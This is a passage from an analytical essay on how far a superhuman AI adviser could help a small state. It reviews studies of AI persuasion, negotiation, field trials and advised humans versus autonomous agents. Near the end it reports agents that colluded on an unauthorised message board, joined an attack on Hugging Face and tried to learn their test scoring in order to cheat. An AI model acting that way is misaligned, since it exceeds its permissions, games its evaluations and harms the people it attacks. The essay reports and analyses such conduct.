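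Giving the model information about its listener, such as age, party and earlier opinions, added less than one point. This counts against the idea that an adviser could control people by tailoring its words to each person, though more detailed private information, such as a secret police file on a general, might help more than survey answers. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points if the trend continued. But the trend was unreliable among models that companies had already refined in their own ways, and a superintelligence might find methods that larger versions of today's models would not.

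Later experiments compared AI with skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, chatted about it for around 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

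| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, while the other rows pool all three. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimate exceeded the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

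The effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, about 40 per cent of the shift remained after a month. Five to ten months after the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Persuasion of this kind could help the state just before a vote, but it would be a poor way to keep an army loyal for two years unless someone kept repeating it.

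In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The AI that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

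Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the same thing would happen in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing that the speaker is a machine may not protect people much. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) cites a study in Hebrew in which AI was as persuasive as humans even though people knew it was an AI.

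All these people could change their minds at almost no risk to themselves. An officer who agrees to arrest a judge risks prison if the plan fails, and may think it wrong even if it succeeds. Nobody has run a persuasion trial with stakes like these, so the results are much better evidence of whether the state could win a referendum than of whether it could get an army to join a coup.

### People as messengers

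In these trials the AI wrote directly to the person it was trying to persuade. Under the advice-only condition, a person has to deliver the AI's words, and researchers have barely tested how much difference that makes. In a related 2023 experiment, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave people arguing online about gun control an AI assistant that suggested more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved, but the listeners' views on gun policy didn't change. However, the assistant was designed to make the discussion more civil, not to win the argument.

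The coached debaters resemble an advised official more closely. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limits. The number of claims closely tracked how persuasive each group was, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

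A minister who repeats the adviser's lines in conversation would therefore lose the advantage that comes from volume. On this evidence, the minister might do only as well as a champion debater. That would still be a large improvement for most ministers, since champion debaters had nearly twice the effect of ordinary people. A superintelligent adviser might also choose much better arguments than today's AI, and people who repeated them would then keep more of its advantage.

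Written messages lose less of the adviser's persuasiveness. In a chat, a clerk could read the adviser's replies and paste them in. At 240 words a minute, reading 294 words takes about 75 seconds, less than the 95 seconds the debaters needed to write 54 words. The clerk could therefore send more than five times as much text without slowing the conversation. The experimenters disabled pasting and limited length and speed together, so nobody knows how well this would work. The state could also publish the adviser's text as a leaflet. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

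The bigger loss is in how many people the state can reach. If each clerk holds 30 conversations a day, 1,000 clerks need 333 days to talk once to each of 10 million voters. By then most of the effect on the first voters would have worn off. Ten thousand clerks could finish in about a month, but the state would have to find them and trust them all to follow the script. An autonomous agent could hold all of these conversations at the same time.

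Human messengers also have an advantage that the trials didn't measure, because the persuaders were strangers to their listeners. A colonel who has served with the same soldiers for years may persuade them with an argument they would ignore from a stranger.

### Negotiation

Negotiators, unlike voters in a survey, usually have plans of their own that depend on rejecting an argument. In the game Diplomacy, players got little from the program Cicero's advice on messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) studied how well Cicero itself negotiated in 24 games. Each game had two to four humans, and Cicero played the remaining countries. The humans knew they were playing against a program.

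Before each round of talks, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if a player then made an unplanned move that another player had suggested. Cicero won 20 of the games, but only 10.9 per cent of its attempts to persuade humans succeeded, compared with 21.1 per cent of humans' attempts to persuade each other.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which every player was a copy of Cicero and only three of the seven could communicate. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres to a player's final total, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's victories therefore seem to come mainly from choosing good moves. This is encouraging for an advised state, since people can carry out good moves without being persuasive. But copies of one program may gain little from communicating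 with each other, so these games probably understate the value of talking to people.

Cicero also had trouble being believed. People thought 14.4 per cent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other humans. Yet an automatic check found that Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other, though only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. People also lied to Cicero more often, marking about 5 per cent of their messages to it as lies, compared with about 2 per cent of those to other humans. If other governments learned that a state's diplomats were using scripts written by an AI, they might also distrust that state more and lie to it more often.

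Newer systems are probably better negotiators than Cicero. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm negotiators did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Both lessons are familiar from human bargaining, so a rival's diplomats probably know them already.

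In 2024 Ryan Shea and colleagues tested an AI coach called ACE that pointed out users' mistakes after a practice negotiation. Users improved more in their next negotiation than people who received no feedback. But a foreign minister with thirty years' experience would probably gain less from correcting beginners' errors. Both studies also used negotiations in which a deal could benefit both sides, whereas a government asked to accept domination may see no deal that would benefit it.

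### Promises that nobody can believe

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would save both sides the cost of war. One reason is that each side hides its strength or exaggerates its resolve. An adviser could help here by working out what a rival would really accept. Another reason is the commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later can't credibly promise not to use that strength.

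Suppose the state and a rival dispute a gas field that will produce 10 units of value a year for ten years. If they fight now, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole field, and the war costs each side 10 units. In two years a new weapon will raise the state's chance of winning from 40 to 80 per cent.

| | Rival receives | State receives |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 60 − 10 = 50 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
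| Promised deal: the rival gets all the gas for two years and 35 units afterwards | 20 + 35 = 55 | 45 |
| State breaks the promise after two years and fights | 20 + 16 − 10 = 26 | 64 − 10 = 54 |

Both sides prefer the promised deal to war now. But after two years the state can get 54 by fighting and only 45 by keeping its promise. To avoid that war, the rival would have to leave the state at least 54 of the remaining 80 units. The rival would then get at most 26, which with the 20 it gets before then makes 46. It expects 50 from attacking today, so it does better by attacking, however well the promise is written.

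The rival attacks only if it knows about the weapon, so the state has a strong reason to hide what its adviser has designed. A smaller shift in power would also be less dangerous. If the weapon raised the state's chance only to 60 per cent, the state would expect 38 from a later war, and a settlement could give the rival as much as 62.

Some conflicts would remain even if everyone kept their promises. The state might offer a neighbour cheap energy and better medicine in return for control of the neighbour's army. Some governments might accept, but a government that values independence above anything the state can offer has no reason to, however well the adviser understands it.

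### When two neighbours combine

The state could ask for less at a time. Suppose its strength is 30 and its two neighbours have 40 each. Every quarter the adviser finds one profitable deal with each neighbour, perhaps a trade agreement or a joint pipeline. Each deal creates 5 units of strength, and the adviser negotiates so well that the state keeps 4.

| Quarter | State | Each neighbour | Both neighbours together |
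|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 46 | 42 | 84 |
| 4 | 62 | 44 | 88 |
| 6 | 78 | 46 | 92 |
| 8 | 94 | 48 | 96 |
| 9 | 102 | 49 | 98 |

Both neighbours gain from every deal, so each has a reason to sign. After six months the state is stronger than either of them, but it isn't stronger than the two combined until the ninth quarter, just after its two-year lead ends. If the neighbours recognise this trend after a year, they can combine their strength, 88 against the state's 62, stop signing deals and demand back some of its gains.

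The adviser would try to keep the two neighbours from forming an alliance. If only one neighbour stops trading, it loses its gains while the other keeps growing, so each would prefer that the other stopped first. The state could also offer one neighbour better terms to stay out of an alliance. But if, from the end of the first year, it gives that neighbour 2 of every 5 units, keeps 3, and makes no deals with the other, it gains on the pair by only 1 unit a quarter and would need another six and a half years to catch up.

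A faster option is to join one neighbour in conquering the other. If they did so after a year and divided the loser's strength of 44 equally, the state would have 84 and its partner 66. The partner would then face a stronger state alone, so it should refuse to help unless it thinks the state would otherwise make the same offer to the other neighbour.

The numbers also depend on the allied neighbours coordinating perfectly. If poor coordination wastes 25% of their combined strength, the state overtakes them in the fifth quarter instead of the ninth. The adviser could therefore help the state as much by making the allies quarrel as by making the state richer.

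Political scientists disagree about how reliably states unite against a rising power. Kenneth Waltz thought they tend to. Stephen Walt argued that states respond mainly to threats, so a strong state that is distant or seems friendly may provoke less resistance. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and colleagues examined systems of states outside modern Europe and found that one state often came to dominate, partly because the others failed to cooperate. The Chinese kingdom of Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC, after using bribery and separate deals to break up their alliances.

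Qin is a good precedent for an adviser who can divide opponents, but its final conquests alone took nine years, and it had spent more than a century building up its army and government. Bismarck worked faster, fighting Denmark in 1864 with Austria's help, Austria in 1866 while France stayed neutral, and France in 1870 while Austria and Russia stayed out. After that he stopped expanding in Europe and worked to prevent a coalition against Germany. France and Russia became allies within four years of his dismissal. His record suggests that excellent diplomacy can delay a coalition for decades, but he did so partly by giving up further conquests.

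### Deals that bind the state

An adviser could also look for ways to make the state's promises believable. In the gas-field example, the state gains 9 units by breaking its promise. If it deposits assets worth 10 with a third country, which it would forfeit by attacking, war brings it only 44, less than the 45 it gets from keeping the deal, so the rival can accept. The state could also admit inspectors, hand over a fortress that it would need for an attack, or share the weapon's design. A superhuman adviser might find such arrangements that no diplomat has thought of.

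These arrangements would make the state safer and richer. But they work by penalizing the state if it exploits its future strength, so a state that signed enough of them to reassure every rival would give up its chance to dominate those rivals. The exception would be an agreement that looks binding but contains a loophole only the adviser has noticed. Rivals who knew about the adviser could protect themselves by refusing complicated treaties and insisting on simple guarantees, such as gold in a foreign vault. Rivals who didn't know would have less reason to be careful, though a state with one per cent of world output would still have to deceive many governments at once.

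The state could instead ally with a single great power and share the adviser's answers in return for protection. It would gain much of the army and industry it lacks, and the two together might well dominate other states. But the great power would also have to promise not to exploit its strength, and once it had the weapon designs and war plans, it might have little further need for its smaller partner.

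## Field trials of people and firms using AI help

The state needs its own officials, technicians and managers to turn the adviser's answers into results, whether it acts alone or under a great power's protection. Field trials give some idea of how much these people might gain from advice. The trials compare the profits, completed tasks or finished products of people or firms that have advice or AI tools with those of others that don't. The advisers in these trials were far from superhuman, but the people they advised were much like those the state would have to rely on.

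### Shopkeepers and novices

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses such as poultry farms, car washes and fast-food joints. Half were given an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could ask anything over WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received business guides, but only one owner mentioned the guides when describing changes to the business, so the trial in effect compared AI advice with no advice.

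On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Businesses that had performed above the median before the trial gained about 15 per cent. The rest lost about 8 per cent, or nearly 10 per cent in the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, with nearly two dozen suggestions for the average owner, but they followed different suggestions. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the weaker owners tended to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which often raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their own business. One cybercafe owner rented out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

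The main weakness is that owners reported their own revenue and profit, and only for about two months after they got the adviser. The explanation is also less certain than the result because it comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers. Stronger businesses may simply have had the cash to buy gaming accessories.

The losses should worry the cabinet more than the average result does. A badly run ministry might do worse with an adviser than without one if the adviser listed sensible options and the ministry chose the wrong ones. A superhuman adviser could leave out the wrong options, but only if it had detailed information about the ministry. GPT-4 had little information about each business beyond what the owner typed.

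Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do hands-on work. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks in a biology laboratory, without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, which four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five of the others (6.6 per cent) completed.

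With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI help makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and some harm, but a gain much above two and a half times looks unlikely. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

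Part of the difficulty was that the models often recommended the wrong materials. As a result, the AI group chose correctly no more often than the other group, though it placed its first orders sooner. A superintelligence would presumably recommend the right materials. Some of the difficulty also came from the novices, four in ten of whom never sent the AI a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys manual skills better than text. This fits what historians have found about tacit knowledge. The state would use trained technicians where it could, and they would need less help with manual skills.

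### More code, the same reviewers

Software companies have gone furthest in using AI, and they keep detailed records of who did what. Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it goes into the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

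The company reached the target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the number in early 2025. The order itself had little effect. A developer's output rose about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising in the following months. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, He and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.46 times.

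Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero. However, He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the new code's value. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so other firms would probably gain less.

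Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company turned to automatic reviewers, which checked 84 per cent of changes by the end, up from about 19 per cent. People checked 68 per cent, down from 89, and often approved changes without comment. Human reviewers left written comments on 21 per cent of changes, down from 39.

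This did no visible harm, since developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but they might not have discovered subtler faults yet. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that developers who use AI for reviewing escape the problem of volume, although overloaded teams may have been the first to adopt AI review.

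If the adviser produces three times as many designs and orders, officials in the advised state would face the same choice between delaying them and no longer reading them closely.

The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause. Still, a state's railways, shipyards and tax offices are probably more like the older projects than the newer ones.

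### From code to customers

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect at stages of software production closer to the customer. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task.

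| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases to users | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. Most had more new apps than before, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

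The developers chose to adopt the tools, so they may have done so during the busiest periods of their careers. Demirer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching developers on earlier activity and by running the same comparison on tools without AI. They couldn't measure software quality directly, and their data leave out most of the software firms write for their own use.

Their explanation is that each stage combines what arrives from the stage before, X, with the human effort available to deal with it, H. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily more of one makes up for a lack of the other, at 0.25. That is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, the output of a stage is

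Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1, doubling X alone raises output by 21 per cent, and even an unlimited X raises it by only 26 per cent. If that output then goes through a second human stage of the same kind, the final gain falls to 10 per cent. But if the people in the first stage become twice as effective, an unlimited X raises that stage's output to about two and a half times its starting level. The adviser would therefore help more by making the engineers who check submarine designs more effective than by producing another thousand designs.

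In the laboratory and in both software studies, people gained most at the step where AI helped directly, and the next human step limited the overall gain. At the software company, that step was review. For app makers it was partly finding users, and for the laboratory novices it was getting an experiment to work after reading the instructions. The state's weapons programme also has such steps, in weapons testing and crew training.

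### Consultants who stayed

*Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reports an older trial that tested what happens when advisers also help with the later steps. It began in 2008 among large Indian textile firms. According to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, the trial covered 17 firms near Mumbai, with 28 plants. Consultants spent about 15 days in each plant, measuring its performance and writing recommendations. In the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms, they then worked with managers for another four months, about 15 days a month.

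They focused on 38 practices that were already standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording every defect and paying bonuses for good work. In the plants that got this extra help, output rose by 9.4 per cent, and productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the first year. J-PAL reports that profit rose by an estimated $325,000 per plant per year.

The six firms in the comparison group had also received recommendations, but according to Innovation Growth Lab, firms that got only the diagnosis typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings. The consultants spent about 15 days per plant working out what to recommend and about 60 days getting people to do it, so an adviser that could make the diagnosis instantly would save only the first 15 days.

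It might shorten the 60 days as well. Bloom and colleagues concluded that firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some managers had never heard of them, and others seem to have doubted they would be profitable. An adviser could tell every manager in the country about the practices on the same day and answer each manager's doubts. But the consultants were also on site, and might notice that a supervisor had stopped filling in the defect log. The state would need people to make such checks in thousands of workplaces.

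With only 17 firms, one or two unusual ones could have changed the results a good deal. The gain can still be compared with the tenfold output estimate's assumption that better organisation alone would triple what firms produce. At 17 per cent a year, a firm would need about seven years to triple its productivity, and nothing in this trial suggests that it could repeat the first year's gain every year. However, the consultants taught only basic methods, and a superhuman adviser might find improvements that no factory has tried.

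*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) revisited the plants nine years after the experiment. They had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Firms most often blamed managers leaving and directors not having enough time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. The state therefore couldn't set up one model shipyard and expect the others to copy it. But slow copying would also protect the state, because foreign rivals that heard about its new methods might take years to adopt them.

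### Slow institutions or fallible advisers

These results fit the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that people and organisations adopt a new technology only as fast as they can change their habits, rules and ways of working, however fast the technology improves. In one of their examples, factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after the first central power station opened. The large gains came only after owners had redesigned whole factories around it. If AI advice follows the same path, most of the benefit will arrive long after the state's two-year lead has ended.

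Their argument applies best to whole economies, but the state doesn't need every firm to change. It might need only one ministry, two shipyards and a few laboratories, and it could put its most capable managers in charge of them. The software company also roughly doubled its code output within a year, though it was eager to adopt AI and its work suited AI unusually well.

The opposing view is that these trials tested fallible advisers and so reveal little about a superhuman one. GPT-4 advised a struggling shopkeeper to cut prices, as it advised everyone else, and the models in the laboratory recommended the wrong materials. A much better adviser would know that this shopkeeper couldn't afford a price cut and would suggest one small change to make right away. It would learn which technician needed a picture and which reviewer was falling behind, and would plan the work accordingly.

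The two views predict different results if only the adviser improves. Researchers could repeat the Kenyan trial for at least a year, giving some owners GPT-4, others the best system of 2026, and a third group the 2026 system with full access to their accounts. If independent experts judged that the advice kept improving but profits stopped rising, Narayanan and Kapoor's reading would be the better one. The opposing view predicts that profits would keep rising and the weaker owners would stop losing money and start to catch up with the stronger ones. Counting suggestions followed or reports written couldn't settle the question, because most of the trials already show gains at that stage.

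Existing studies provide only hints about whether better advice would improve results. Demirer and colleagues found that the earliest tools raised releases by 10 per cent and all three generations together raised them by 30 per cent, so better AI improved the final result, though far less than it increased the amount of code. But the later tools also did more of the work themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better advice. The best contrary evidence comes from the Indian firms that received only a diagnosis. Their recommendations were specific to each plant, and the same practices worked elsewhere, yet the firms didn't adopt the harder ones. A superhuman adviser might have persuaded them, or found an easier practice that achieved the same thing, but no trial has yet tested whether it could.

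## Advised humans against autonomous agents

A rival could avoid such delays by letting its AI agents act without human approval, while the state's officials still read each recommendation and carry out the ones they accept. The rival's agents may be much less intelligent than the state's adviser, but they can make far more decisions and make them sooner.

### Fifty officers

If fifty officers each review forty recommendations a day, they make 2,000 decisions a day and have about twelve minutes for each. Agents aren't limited in this way, because their owner can run more copies as long as it has the hardware. Anthropic's automatic monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or about 32 million a day. Approving them all would take about 800,000 officers at forty decisions a day each.

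Many of those decisions were probably trivial, and an officer can approve a plan that contains hundreds of small steps. The adviser can also choose which 2,000 questions the officers see. This helps more when some decisions matter much more than others. If 100,000 decisions arise in a day and all matter equally, the officers settle 2 per cent of what is at stake. But if the second most important decision matters half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the top 2,000 account for about 68 per cent.

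### Fast contests and slow ones

Delay matters more in some contests than in others. Suppose an opportunity loses half its value in every period of length h, and people take longer than agents by a time d. The advised actor then matches its rival only if its decisions are

2^(d/h)

times as good. The table applies this to six contests, with invented times.

| Contest | Extra delay from using people | Time for an opportunity to lose half its value | How many times as good the advised decisions must be |
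|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfight | 2 seconds | 1 second | 4 |
| Trading on news | 1 minute | 5 seconds | About 4,000 |
| Defending a network | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 16 |
| Border crisis | 6 hours | 1 day | 1.2 |
| Making an alliance | 3 weeks | 3 months | 1.2 |
| Choosing a weapon to build | 3 weeks | 1 year | 1.04 |

Doubling the delay would raise the figure for a dogfight from 4 to 16, but the figure for an alliance only to about 1.4. There is also a limit to how much better an adviser's judgement can be. If the rival's agents already achieve 80 per cent of what a perfect decision would, even a perfect adviser can be only 1.25 times as good as they are. That is enough for the last three contests but far too little for the first three.

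In 2020 the American defence research agency DARPA held simulated dogfights in which a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The program was given its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot often wouldn't have. Still, an adviser with no network connection can't help a pilot during a fight. It can only improve the aircraft, training and tactics beforehand.

In trading, speed also makes mistakes more expensive. In 2012, faulty software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. A state can stay out of fast trading, but it can't as easily stop others from attacking its networks.

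### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured how well agents attack simulated networks. One exercise has 32 steps, ending in full control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model became the first to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

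A later exercise used a better-protected network with no planted entry point. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. An officer reading 240 words a minute would need about 3,800 hours to read that much text. Much of it was probably the same text processed repeatedly, but reading even a tenth would take 380 hours, about 25 times as long as the run itself. To keep up, the officer would have to approve actions based on short summaries.

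Agents can be much faster on narrower problems. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds on a software-analysis task that might take an expert 12 hours, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today. That is about 70 times as fast.

Neither network had a security team actively defending it. In the harder exercise, AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the exercises show what agents can do alone but not how far an advised person would fall behind them.

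The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly agents can gather in large numbers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over a week, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hundreds were taking part within hours of one agent finding a way in. Their most common reason was to learn how their test would be scored so that they could cheat.

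A government that wanted 700 people for such an attack would have to find them, brief them and trust them all to keep quiet. Nobody had to recruit OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI had not wanted an attack.

### Teams of people and machines

An advised actor might hope to outdo machines acting alone, as people working with machines once did in chess. Eight large "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let players consult any program they liked, and some weak players with several programs beat the same programs playing alone.

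*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, later compared 850 performances from these tournaments with 849 by computers alone from the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched that program's first choice, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Most of the computers' best results for average error came from one set of games, perhaps because the programs had more time to calculate.

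Part of the advantage came from people investigating further and choosing when two programs recommended different moves. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, a 2015 blog post, uses a puzzle to show how a weak player can correct a much stronger program. Suppose the program plays perfectly except in one position. For each legal move, the player has the program play out the rest of the game against itself. If the recommended move leads to a loss but another leads to a win, the player should switch. With 30 legal moves and 40 moves left in the game, the check takes about 1,200 program moves.

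The cabinet could similarly ask its adviser to argue through every alternative to a plan. But a chess game played to the end has a definite result, while the cabinet would have only the adviser's prediction of how a war would end. The check also assumes that the program's errors are accidental, so it wouldn't expose a deceptive adviser.

The human advantage in chess didn't last. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that once programs became strong enough, it no longer made sense to have a person choose between them. When new kinds of program appeared and the choice mattered again, another program did the choosing.

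Research on other tasks fits this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compares each human-AI team with whichever member did better alone and gives the difference in standard deviations. A negative figure means the team did worse.

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member |
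|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person better than AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and people advised by the AI 69 per cent. Advice closed 14 of the 18 percentage points between people and the AI, and people lost the other four by overruling the AI when it was right. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, a task at which people were better than the AI, people advised by the AI did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Giving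 people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference.

These results are encouraging if the state would otherwise have no adviser, since teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but discouraging if a rival has equally good AI that needs nobody's approval. However, most of the experiments involved choices between fixed options, and Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that a person or an AI couldn't attempt alone, which include much of what the state wants to do.

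In a trial first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues described medical problems to 1,298 British adults and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in under 35 per cent, no better than people who used other sources. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion. A superhuman adviser would ask for the missing details, but its user would still have to answer correctly.

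Champion debaters coached by AI were also less persuasive than the AI. Cicero's eight wins in twelve Diplomacy games are weaker evidence, since the people it advised mostly ignored its advice.

### Military staffs

Armed forces already use AI advice while keeping people in charge of decisions. In 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, which uses language models to help two American regional commands draft and compare plans. The company said people would oversee the system's work. The Maven targeting system shows how far AI advice can reduce the staff needed for work that is mostly gathering and sorting information.

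Faster planning can also shift the delay to the commander's review. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, AI software produced about ten plans in eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. A Space Force general said afterwards that some of the software's plans weren't workable. A commander who spent five minutes reviewing each plan would need about 50 minutes for the software's ten, but about 31 minutes for the staff's three, including the time to produce them. The state's adviser could avoid this delay by offering one excellent plan, if the commander were willing to accept it without seeing alternatives.

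### What autonomy cost in 2026

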